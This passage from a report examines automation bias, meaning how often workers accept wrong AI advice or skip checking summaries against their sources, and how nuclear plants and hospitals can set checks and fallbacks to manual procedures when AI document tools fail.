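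The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

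In the 560 assessments with AI, the experts changed a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one 38 times (about 7%) and a wrong judgement to the AI's correct one only 29 times. Yet on average, the AI brought their estimates closer to the true percentage. An operator who looked only at average accuracy would approve the tool without learning about the 38 harmful changes. Some of those may be ordinary changes of mind, though, because estimates of this kind vary a lot and no group repeated the task without AI.

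*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports an experiment on people who review AI output in bulk. The researchers recruited 2,784 members of the US public online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. Everyone had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Their attitudes predicted performance better than their age or other demographics did, and those more sceptical of AI caught more errors.

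### Why the rates differ

Published rates of automation bias run from under 1% to well over half, partly because researchers use different denominators. *Stuck on Suggestions* divides by all assessments made with AI, including the many in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with a much more accurate AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist adopted its error in 12. That is 0.2% of all assessments but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. An operator needs the second figure to judge the fallback, because it measures how often workers follow the tool when it is wrong.

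Time pressure had a mixed effect in the study by Rosbach and colleagues, which set a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts abandoned correct judgements 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, though with so few cases the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in frequency. When they did abandon a correct judgement, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under the countdown, compared with 19 without it. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were short of time.

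Workers are also more likely to let an error stand when correcting it takes more effort, as the emissions experiment showed. This is a problem in nuclear power and medicine, where reporting a fault often means filling in a form. If flagging a bad summary takes ten minutes and accepting it takes one click, some workers will accept it. A missing result takes the most effort to correct, because the worker has to repeat the search.

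Expertise seems to protect people, though not reliably. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the more experienced experts relied less on the AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker, or absent, when experts did something close to their real job. The physicians in Pakistan were an exception, since they were experts doing a familiar task, but their patients were fictitious, and they might have been more careful with real ones.

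People also differ in whether they form their own view before seeing advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with US Army cadets at West Point. Participants made an identification, saw advice and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The students in Skitka's simulator, who followed 65% of wrong instructions, had no earlier answer of their own to defend.

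A tool's accuracy alone can't predict the accuracy of the people who use it, because that depends heavily on the person and the task. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) slide on the NRC's website, recommends testing the human and the AI together. The published figures for Atomic Canyon's search models measure only the software.

### Training, warnings and other remedies

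Skitka tested several remedies in a second simulator experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second learned that they had to. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them. This training cut commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. It had no effect on omissions, which is the best evidence in these experiments that a missing result is a harder problem than a wrong one.

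*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, is more pessimistic and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", because the trained students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

Half of the students in the second experiment also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Unsurprisingly, it made no difference, because a warning on every answer doesn't help users tell which one is wrong. A warning that varied from case to case did better in a trial by the team behind the Pakistani study. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians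 also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy score based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The gain is smaller than the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, and it depends on the other models detecting the error. They may do this well when researchers have planted an obvious mistake, but less well when all the models share the same error. They are likely to help even less with omissions, because AI checkers are poor at detecting what a summary has left out.

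Some designers would rather hide doubtful advice than label it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that they made fewer errors overall but more often missed a condition that was present. They may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that all was well, as the students did with their aid. A document assistant should therefore state when it has declined to answer, so that an engineer doesn't mistake the missing answer for an empty search result.

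Explanations also do not reliably protect workers from a tool's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the harm. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that citations can even make wrong advice more persuasive.

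Operators already make workers accountable by requiring a signature. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested accountability with professional pilots on airline-style flights and found that telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing confirming signals, so a worker's sincere statement that they checked is weak evidence that they did. In the emissions experiment, bonuses for accuracy also had no consistent effect.

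Adding a second person is another common safeguard. In Skitka's experiment, pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. The second student had arithmetic to do at the same time, much as a colleague in a control room has other duties. A reviewer who sees only the tool's summary can overlook the same missing report as the first reader.

Operators could instead make errors less rare by planting known ones. Evans and colleagues suggest adding test cases to a hospital's routine work to audit how many cancers its radiologists miss. The evidence that this approach improves detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods of reducing misses. Only one worked, giving people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening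 Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each mammogram. A nuclear plant would also have to make sure that nobody acted on a planted error.

The remaining remedy is an independent first judgement, in which workers commit to an answer before they see the tool's. They can then compare the two answers. It is the only one of these remedies that could expose a missing document, because the worker's own search may turn it up. The cadets and the public resisted most wrong advice after answering first, but that experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order helped. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders, with the AI giving either the first or the second opinion. Both orders improved on conventional resources.

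A first judgement also takes time. A diagnosis may take only a minute, but for a document search the worker would have to search manually every time, which cancels the time saved by the tool. A plant could require manual searches for a random sample and for any search that feeds into a safety decision. The sample would help the plant estimate what the tool misses, and would also keep some workers in practice at searching without the tool.

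## Do workers check a summary against its source?

As The Markup noted, a wrong AI summary leaves the source document unchanged, and newer tools put that document within a click. This defence of summaries only covers workers who click. Unless they already know the answer, workers catch an error in a summary by opening the source and noticing that the two disagree:

P(error caught) = P(source opened) × P(disagreement noticed, given that the source is open)

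As a hypothetical example, suppose workers open the source for 20% of summaries and notice 80% of the errors in those they check. If wrong summaries look no more suspicious than correct ones, workers catch 16% of all errors. Noticing every error in the summaries they check would raise that only to 20%.

### Where the rules require the procedure

For some jobs in a nuclear plant, workers must open the source. A US plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, require written procedures for a standard list of activities. According to the NRC's *Interpretation* of this requirement, workers must carry out the actions a procedure prescribes, but they don't need to have a copy in hand or sign off each step. An industry standard that the NRC cites also requires written rules for using procedures.

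Plants give each procedure a level of use, and *Human Performance Tool Spotlight* lists four. Workers hold a "continuous use" procedure and check each step as they go. A "reference use" procedure has to be at the job site, while an "information use" procedure can stay in the library. Multi-level procedures use different levels for different sections.

Continuous use protects well against a bad summary. If the summary gives a 60-minute limit for running a pump without its oil cooler, the worker still reaches the step that gives the 30-minute limit and its temperature condition. The remaining danger is that the tool leads the worker to follow the wrong procedure or an old revision.

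The looser levels depend on workers knowing when to check the procedure. ABS Group's *Procedure Use Discouraged* describes an operator who left a procedure behind because it was for reference only. He thought he knew how to set the valves, but he got one wrong and overflowed a tank. This example did not involve AI, but a worker who has just read a fluent summary has even more reason to feel sure of the steps.

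All these rules apply to someone carrying out a procedure. They don't cover much of the reading that comes earlier. An engineer who wants to know whether a valve has failed this way before, or which of 40 old reports are worth reading, can rely on summaries alone without breaking any rule on procedure use.

Dismissing a document as irrelevant is especially risky, because the worker then has no reason to open it later. Suppose 10 of the 40 reports are relevant, and one summary in ten gives the wrong impression of whether its report is relevant. The engineer opens nine relevant reports and three irrelevant ones, and dismisses one relevant report unread. Opening the three irrelevant reports shows the engineer that their summaries overstated their importance. The engineer doesn't discover the more harmful mistake, and may conclude that the tool errs on the side of caution.

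### How often people open the source

People seem to rarely open a source when nothing forces them to. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates ask nine chat systems questions and judge the accuracy of the answers. The researchers recorded how often the students hovered over a reference, which often brings up a preview, and how often they clicked on one. Both rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

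Twelve students are too few for a reliable estimate, and mouse movements don't show whether someone read a reference without moving the cursor to it. The students also had little at stake in questions such as why leaves change colour, so a nuclear engineer or a doctor would presumably check more. But unlike a busy worker who just wants an answer, the students had explicit instructions to evaluate accuracy.

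Surveys give higher figures, but they disagree widely. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. 1.4% said they always verified the answers and 3.9% said they never did. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. The gap between 1.4% and 38% suggests that the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how, so neither survey is a good guide to behaviour at work.

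One participant in the 2025 study explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". This is a sensible way to save time when a bad answer is garbled or contradicts what the reader knows, but it doesn't catch a summary that reads well and leaves out a temperature condition. Others said they checked more when a mistake would matter more, which is a better rule for safety-critical work because the reader doesn't have to notice something wrong before checking.

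Large collections of real chatbot conversations don't settle whether workers check summaries against their sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots. Among answers that users could have checked, 31.9% referred to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies, but a user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that produced the claim. The records don't show whether anyone opened a source.

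No nuclear plant or hospital appears to have published how often its workers open the source behind an AI summary. PG&E made Neutron available to all 1,300 workers at Diablo Canyon by autumn 2025 and has reported that they find documents faster, but this doesn't show whether they read them.

The most detailed hospital data come from Scout, a tool that Duke University Health System built to search and summarise patient records. Every claim in a Scout answer has a citation, which users can click to open a card with the supporting note or data point. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, counted 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. Their stated measures cover adoption, repeat use, response time and cost, but not how often users opened the cards. A hospital that logs every task could probably log those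 clicks too.

Scout's record also shows why users might not check its summaries against the source. In an earlier randomised trial, it cut the time for a task by 37.6% and improved completeness, and a manual review of 187 claims found no fabricated ones. That result is still compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 1.6%, and Scout's users have since read far more than 187 claims.

### What a worker would find there

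Confirming that a cited source exists is now a weak test. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that only 1–2% of the citations examined were made up. A much more common problem is a real source that doesn't support the claim.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had an AI model check 761,495 citations from ten search assistants against the cited pages. In 30.6% of cases, the assistant's sentence distorted its source or had no basis in it. The rate ranged from 12% to 45% across assistants.

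In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in long research reports. In reports by the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. The share of supported claims fell with more searching, from 79% when GPT-5.4 could use its search tools twice to 17% when it could use them 150 times. The scoring may be harsh, since it treats a citation as covering every uncited sentence before it.

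Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced, the open web and AI judges. A tool that searches a plant's own controlled documents will probably do better. But workers often judge a citation by whether the link opens and the title looks right, and most of the unsupported claims in these studies would have passed that test.

Reading the cited page is a much stronger check. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked seven AI systems about facts that had recently changed, such as which club a footballer plays for. In 27 of the 33 cases where an outdated answer came with a citation for the fact in question, the cited page contradicted the answer, so a reader who opened it would have seen the error. The models often answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening any page. Those answers were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with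 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

Clicking through to the cited source helps much less when that source is an outdated procedure, because the summary matches it, and the match may even make the worker more confident.

### Reading the source and still accepting the error

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* describes a study in which physicians had to look at an AI assistant's sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone, then saw the answer of the assistant, CORA, and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted. Before keeping or changing their own answer, they had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer.

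Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After using the assistant, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA's answer was correct 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one cited passage supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

The danger arose when the physician was right and CORA was wrong. In those cases, physicians kept their correct answer 23 of 25 times when no passage seemed to support CORA, but only 8 of 23 times when at least one did.

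These groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the second result runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't assign supportive passages at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing and then read the passage generously. The questions with misleading passages may also have been harder. Everyone saw citations, so the study can't show whether the physicians would have resisted wrong advice better without citations. But the passages were in front of them all, so failure to open the source can't explain the 15 correct answers they gave up.

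Looking at the source helped much more in an experiment with videos. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people factual questions about short online videos. Some had only the videos, and others could also ask an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant gave helpful answers for two rounds and then mostly false ones in the third. Compared with having no AI, the false answers lowered accuracy by 5–9 percentage points among people who had watched the relevant part of the video, and by 29–32 points among those who had not. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in all conditions. People chose whether to watch, so those who did may also have been more careful in other ways.

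The most likely reason the results differ is what the sources contained. A video that states a fact directly contradicts a wrong answer, but a textbook passage about the right disease can be accurate without settling which treatment a particular patient needs. By the same reasoning, a worker who opens the procedure should notice a wrong time limit for a pump. A worker who opens five old failure reports may not notice a wrong explanation of why the pump is overheating, because the reports could all be true and describe a different fault.

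### Full text, passages or an explanation

What a tool shows beside its answer also affects how many errors people catch. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, recruited 162 US adults online. Each judged 15 answers that an AI had extracted from three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had replaced 30% of the answers, on average, with plausible wrong ones. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant, and another against a second AI model's explanation of the answer.

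Irons and colleagues published each group's accuracy and the share of answers it accepted. Together with the 30% error rate, these give the share of all answers that were wrong and accepted anyway:

wrong answers accepted = (share accepted − accuracy + 30%) / 2

For the group with AI explanations, this is (86.5% − 80.8% + 30%) / 2, or about 18% of all answers. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, this group missed about 18 of every 30 errors. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation and are approximate.

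| Material for checking | Accuracy | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 25.4 seconds | 41% | 98% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people given the AI explanation caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups. They also had more trust in the AI that produced the answers, and were just as confident in their own judgements. People given passages were the most suspicious, and rejected about one in six correct answers.

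Overall accuracy would be even more misleading with a better tool. If only 2% of the tool's answers were wrong and each group kept the same habits, overall accuracy would be about 97% with explanations, 91% with the full article and 84% with passages. An operator that chose a display by overall accuracy would pick explanations, which let most errors through.

The participants were members of the public with no stake in the articles, and professionals might be harder to persuade. The explanations came from a small model instructed to justify the answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one instead. A model that set out the evidence on both sides might do less harm. Longer answers were harder to check. For those that combined several facts, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also more accurate than people with passages, though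 that difference could be due to chance.

Irons and colleagues excluded any article for which a participant had barely used the material provided. Their results therefore show how well people check once they look at the material, but don't show how often they would look at it on the job. All the planted errors were wrong results, so the experiment also can't show which display would help people notice that a result is missing.

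### Designs that help and designs that only reassure

An explanation from a second model is the clearest example of a feature that raises confidence more than it protects against errors. Links alone can have the same effect. Møller and colleagues cite a study by Li and Aral in which reference links raised people's trust in AI answers even when the links were wrong or invented.

Confidence labels are also unreliable because people disagree about what they mean. One person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed took "high confidence" to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. In their experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and source icons slightly changed how accurate an answer seemed. The experiment measured people's impressions, so it can't show whether the labels led anyone to check the answer.

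There is better evidence for showing quoted passages beside each claim. In the CSIRO experiment, they reduced the time per answer by more than a quarter without reducing the share of errors caught. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed also preferred excerpts to plain links because excerpts take less effort to check. Even so, at 33 seconds per claim, checking a summary with 20 claims would take 11 minutes, so workers will still check only some of the claims.

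*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a design that made this kind of checking faster still. Clicking on a sentence in the summary opens the original note beside it, scrolls to the closest matching sentence and highlights it. Forty-six clinicians gave the design an average usability score of 86 out of 100. The study used fictitious patients and didn't measure whether the clinicians caught more errors.

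The software behind this design finds the matching sentence by similarity of meaning and classifies a match above a set threshold as "verified". That term is too strong, because a sentence and its opposite can score as very similar, as they can in search. Highlighting a sentence can also distract readers from a condition in the next one, so the display should include the surrounding text, as this one does.

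Forcing workers to open the source addresses the low click rates, but nobody has shown how many errors it prevents in real work. The dermatology study suggests it isn't enough when the source needs interpretation. It should work better for facts the source states outright, particularly if the worker has to do something with them. For example, a summary could leave the pump's time limit blank until the worker enters it from the current procedure. Workers would soon resent doing this for every sentence, so an operator would have to reserve it for the few facts that change what someone does to the equipment.

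None of these designs deals with omissions, because a missing statement has no citation to click. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a rehabilitation clinician's complaint that an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital listed the patient's new medicines but didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or say whether the patient had had a seizure. Checking each statement against the record would have confirmed the list but left those questions unanswered. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* therefore recommends using AI summaries as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for reading the chart.

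A tool can help workers notice some of what a summary leaves out. *CARE* (2026) describes software that flags sentences in a medical record that may be important but are missing from the summary. With the flags, the share of important omissions that came to a clinician's attention rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. Many of the flags were false alarms, though the clinicians' own choices were about as imprecise. The evidence is preliminary because the test included only three clinicians, all of them co-authors.

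Such software can only flag text that the tool has read, so the summary should also state what the tool did not search. Between May and July 2026, Duke withdrew Scout's option to search a patient's entire history, which was expensive, and replaced it with a two-year window. Scout would now miss an allergy that a doctor mentioned only in a note eight years ago, even if every citation in its summary were accurate. A plant's document tool could have similar gaps, such as unreadable scans, paper files or records that arrived after the last update. No published experiment seems to have tested whether stating these limits changes what workers do. But a line such as "not searched: notes before August 2024" identifies the records to search by hand, which a general warning to verify everything does not.

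## Deciding when to stop using the tool

Noticing a problem with an AI tool's result helps only if someone then stops relying on the tool. An organization can leave that decision to the worker using it, or define in advance the conditions that trigger a switch to the fallback. The organization also has to decide how much to switch off. A worker might stop using the tool for one question, a department might keep the search but stop using the summaries, or the plant might withdraw the tool altogether.

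### Five triggers

| Trigger | Measurement | Who may act | Speed | Failures it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Whether the tool responds within a set time | Any worker | Minutes | Any failure that still produces an answer |
| Automatic check on the output | Whether an answer passes fixed tests, such as citing a current revision | The software, by withholding the answer | Seconds | Missing documents and errors outside the tests |
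| Performance threshold | Error rate or recall on a sample | The manager responsible for the tool | Weeks or months | A single bad answer, or a fault the sample doesn't cover |
| Worker's doubt | The result against what the worker already knows | The worker, for the task in hand | Immediate | Plausible errors and most omissions |
| Periodic comparison with manual work | Documents that one search finds and the other misses | The reviewer, who reports to the manager | Days to months | Documents that both searches miss |

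Even an outage leaves a decision to make, because workers may keep retrying in the hope that the tool comes back. The latest moment to give up is:

latest time to switch = time available − time the manual procedure takes

If a crew needs an answer within 60 minutes and a manual search takes 40, the crew can wait at most 20 minutes for the tool before starting the search. A sensible limit would be shorter, since the manual search may overrun.

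Software can check every answer automatically. For the pump without its oil cooler, it could confirm that the cited procedure is the current revision and contains the words "30 minutes", but an answer that drops the temperature condition would pass both checks.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance on AI in industrial control, recommends setting a performance threshold, a level of accuracy below which the operator returns to a system without AI. This method is slow to catch a decline in accuracy when errors are rare. Suppose a plant checks 50 answers a month and suspends the tool if it finds three or more errors. If the true error rate is an acceptable 2%, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about 8% of months. If the rate triples to 6%, the plant still has about a 42% chance of missing the change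 in any one month. Checking more answers would reduce both mistakes but take more staff time.

A worker who doubts an answer should be able to search by hand at once, without asking permission. But putting a suspended tool back into service affects everyone who uses it, so that should require evidence that the fault is gone and a decision by someone other than the worker who wants the tool back.

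Periodic comparison is the only one of the five that looks directly for missing documents. Suppose the tool finds eight relevant reports, a separate manual search finds six, and five appear on both lists. The manual search provides a rough test of the tool:

tool's recall ≈ reports found by both / reports found manually = 5 / 6 ≈ 83%

The same reasoning gives an estimate of the total number of relevant reports, including those that neither search found:

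total ≈ (8 × 6) / 5 ≈ 10

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the two searches miss documents independently, so the person searching by hand must not see the tool's list first. If both searches miss a document because its scan is unreadable, the tool's recall will look better than it is. With only six reports the estimate is very uncertain, so a plant would need to combine many comparisons.

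### Missed errors and needless switches

Many automatic checks produce a score, and the operator must choose the score at which workers switch to the manual procedure. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and each manual search takes half an hour. The values in the table are invented.

| Setting | Wrong answers flagged, out of 20 | Right answers flagged, out of 980 | Share of flags that are justified | Time spent on manual searches |
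|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 | 196 | 8% | 106 hours |
| Medium | 12 | 49 | 20% | 31 hours |
| Lenient | 6 | 10 | 38% | 8 hours |

Moving from the medium to the strict setting catches four more errors but causes 147 more needless searches. That is worthwhile if a missed error does at least 37 times as much harm as a needless search (147 / 4), which seems likely when the error could damage safety equipment. The lenient setting might be enough for a question about where to find a training form. An operator can therefore use different settings for different tasks.

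The calculation assumes that workers respond to every flag. Under the strict setting, more than nine flags in ten are false alarms, and workers may start to ignore them. If they act on fewer than three-quarters of the flags, the strict setting catches fewer errors than the medium one would if they acted on every flag. In its design advice on fallbacks for AI products, Microsoft warns about frequent disruption of this kind, switches that come too late to help, and users who don't know how to take over.

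The tool's own stated confidence is the easiest score to obtain, but an operator should test it before relying on it. Suppose the tool gives 200 answers with 90% confidence, and engineers who check them against the source documents find that 150 are correct. The accuracy is 75%, so a plant that trusted the stated confidence would expect 20 wrong answers and get 50.

The test has to show that the tool's wrong answers tend to get lower confidence scores than its right ones. Scores that are accurate on average aren't enough, because if a tool gives every answer a score of 90% and is right 90% of the time, no threshold can separate the wrong answers from the right ones. The test also has to use the plant's own questions, because a tool's scores may be reliable for questions about public regulations but unreliable for questions that use local nicknames for equipment.

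An update to the tool can invalidate an earlier test of whether its confidence scores match its accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) showed that the model's confidence on a set of multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before the final stages of training, but much less closely afterwards. A confidence score also usually reflects only the passages the tool has found, so a high score gives little assurance that the search found every relevant report.

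### Paper procedures behind the screen

Planning for this kind of switch has a longer history in nuclear control rooms. A computer-based procedure shows the crew each step of an emergency procedure, reads the relevant plant data and indicates whether the plant meets the step's conditions. If the software fails during an emergency, the crew can't wait for a repair, so they need a backup, usually on paper.

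*Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the criteria that NRC staff use to review control-room displays, including computer-based procedures. It calls for paper procedures that are consistent with the screen version, and for a way to show the crew, after a switch to paper, which procedures were open, which steps were complete and which conditions still needed monitoring. A printer could do this by printing a status sheet at regular intervals. Without such a record, a crew could repeat or skip a step.

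NRC's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002) describes a simulator study of the switch to manual procedures. Five crews from Beznau, a Swiss nuclear plant, were learning to use computer-based procedures along with new alarms and displays. In one exercise, a small leak of reactor coolant had shut down the simulated reactor. When the crew reached step 10 of the first emergency procedure, the trainers turned off the new systems and told the crew it had lost the plant computer.

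The shift supervisor then had to find the right place in the paper procedure and continue. Operators at the control boards had to read out values that the software had been supplying, and the shift engineer had to monitor the critical safety functions by hand. All five crews did this smoothly. Afterwards, they said they had missed the computer's trend graphs most.

The result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The accident was simple, and the software failed early, before the crews had moved through several procedures. The crews had long experience with paper and had only just started using the software. The trainers also announced the failure, so the exercise tested how well crews switch to paper but not whether they recognise the need to.

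Three other incidents in the study are more relevant to silent failures. In each, the software directed a crew to do something inappropriate, and the crew overrode it. In one, the reactor was not supposed to cool faster than 55 degrees an hour. The software's average for the past hour was within that limit, so it recommended cooling the reactor further. The board operators saw from the recent trend that the rate was already above 60 degrees an hour, and the crew decided against further cooling. The instructor said other crews had wrongly followed the software's recommendation in the same situation.

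In two of the three incidents, someone other than the supervisor using the software noticed the problem. NRC suggests that a person may scrutinise a step less closely once the computer has marked it as satisfied. The board operators had separate instruments and could challenge the supervisor. An organisation that lets only the tool's user call for a switch to manual procedures would lose this protection. An engineer who works alone with a document assistant also lacks it, since no colleague is watching a different display.

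The decision is harder when the tool fails only partially. *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot study at a training simulator that covered three kinds of failure, in which the software stopped evaluating steps correctly, lost track of the crew's place, or failed completely. A crew might continue for some time with software that wrongly marks a step as satisfied. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) therefore covers how displays can help operators detect degraded systems as well as how to manage them.

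The switch to manual procedures can also fail. *Human Reliability Analysis for Computerized Procedures* (Boring, Gertman and Le Blanc, 2011) discusses failures unique to computerised procedures that analysts should consider when they estimate the chance of human error. An obvious example is a crew that can't transfer to its backup when the software crashes.

### Take-off speeds on a flight bag

Pilots calculate take-off speeds on tablets or laptops called electronic flight bags. A pilot enters the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather, and the software returns the speeds and engine setting. Many airlines have both pilots calculate separately and compare the results. If the results differ, the pilots stop and find the mistake. They also check whether the speeds look reasonable for the weight.

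In March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 at Melbourne missed an error in their take-off calculation. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the calculation used a weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 tonnes, so the laptop returned speeds and a thrust setting for a much lighter aircraft. The tail struck the runway, and the aircraft ran past the end before it climbed. It returned safely with all 275 people on board.

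At Melbourne, the crew relied on one pilot checking the other's entry, and the check failed. The pilots also didn't notice that the weight entered in the laptop differed from the correct weight in the aircraft's flight computer. According to the Bureau, the pilots flew several types of aircraft at widely varying weights, which may have weakened their sense of a reasonable take-off speed.

Basic physics gives an idea of how large an error a plausibility check can detect. With the same wing settings, the speed an aircraft needs to fly rises roughly with the square root of its weight:

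speed from wrong weight / correct speed ≈ √(262.9 / 362.9) ≈ 0.85

A speed 15% too low should stand out to a pilot who knows what to expect. If the weight entered had been only 20 tonnes too low, the speed would have been about 3% too low, and a rough check would probably have missed the error. Separate calculations can also catch small typing errors if each pilot takes the weight from a reliable source. If both copy the same wrong number from the same sheet, their results will agree and comparing them won't reveal the error.

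Document searches also need an independent check. Asking an assistant the same question twice is a poor one, because both searches use the same index. Searching the original database is better, and an engineer's rough expectation of the result also helps. If a valve type has been in service for 30 years and the tool finds no failures, the engineer should be suspicious.

### Rules for a document assistant

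The table applies these triggers to a document-search assistant at a nuclear plant. In each case, the worker has a specific next step, and someone else must consider whether the problem affects more than one question.

| Situation | What the worker does | What the tool's manager does |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Retries once, then searches manually. Does not record "none found". | Checks whether others have the same problem and, if so, announces an outage. |
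| An answer without a source | Treats it as a hint, and uses it only after finding a source document that supports it. | Has the software withhold such answers if they recur. |
| Conflicting sources | Opens both and checks their revisions and which equipment they cover. If both still seem to apply, pauses the task and asks the owner of the procedures. | Removes superseded revisions from the search or labels them clearly. |
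| An apparently complete list for a safety-related task | Has someone search manually, without seeing the list, before anyone relies on it. | Records what each search missed and updates the estimate of recall. |
| An error discovered later | Stops any work that still depends on the answer and reports the error. | Suspends the affected function and starts a look-back. |

Falling back to a manual search may not resolve a conflict between sources. If the plant has two current procedures with different time limits for the same pump, a manual search will find both. The fault is then in the records, and only someone with authority over the procedures can correct it.

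When the tool returns a list that looks complete, staff have to decide whether to repeat the search by hand based on the task, so the plant must define in advance which tasks qualify. A search for earlier failures of a valve that cools the reactor in an emergency probably should qualify, but a search for background reading should not. The definition should not be so broad that staff spend most of their time repeating searches, or so narrow that it misses important work.

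When a safety-related task can't wait for the manual search, the worker should put the equipment in a safe state if possible. If that isn't possible, the person in charge has to decide whether to proceed, and should know that the search is incomplete.

### Finding earlier work that relied on an error

If a plant discovers that its assistant has been giving a wrong time limit, switching to the manual procedure doesn't correct the work already done. The plant also needs a look-back, a search for earlier work that relied on the tool. Manufacturers do something similar when they use batch numbers to recall a faulty part.

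CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. For a document assistant, a useful log would contain:

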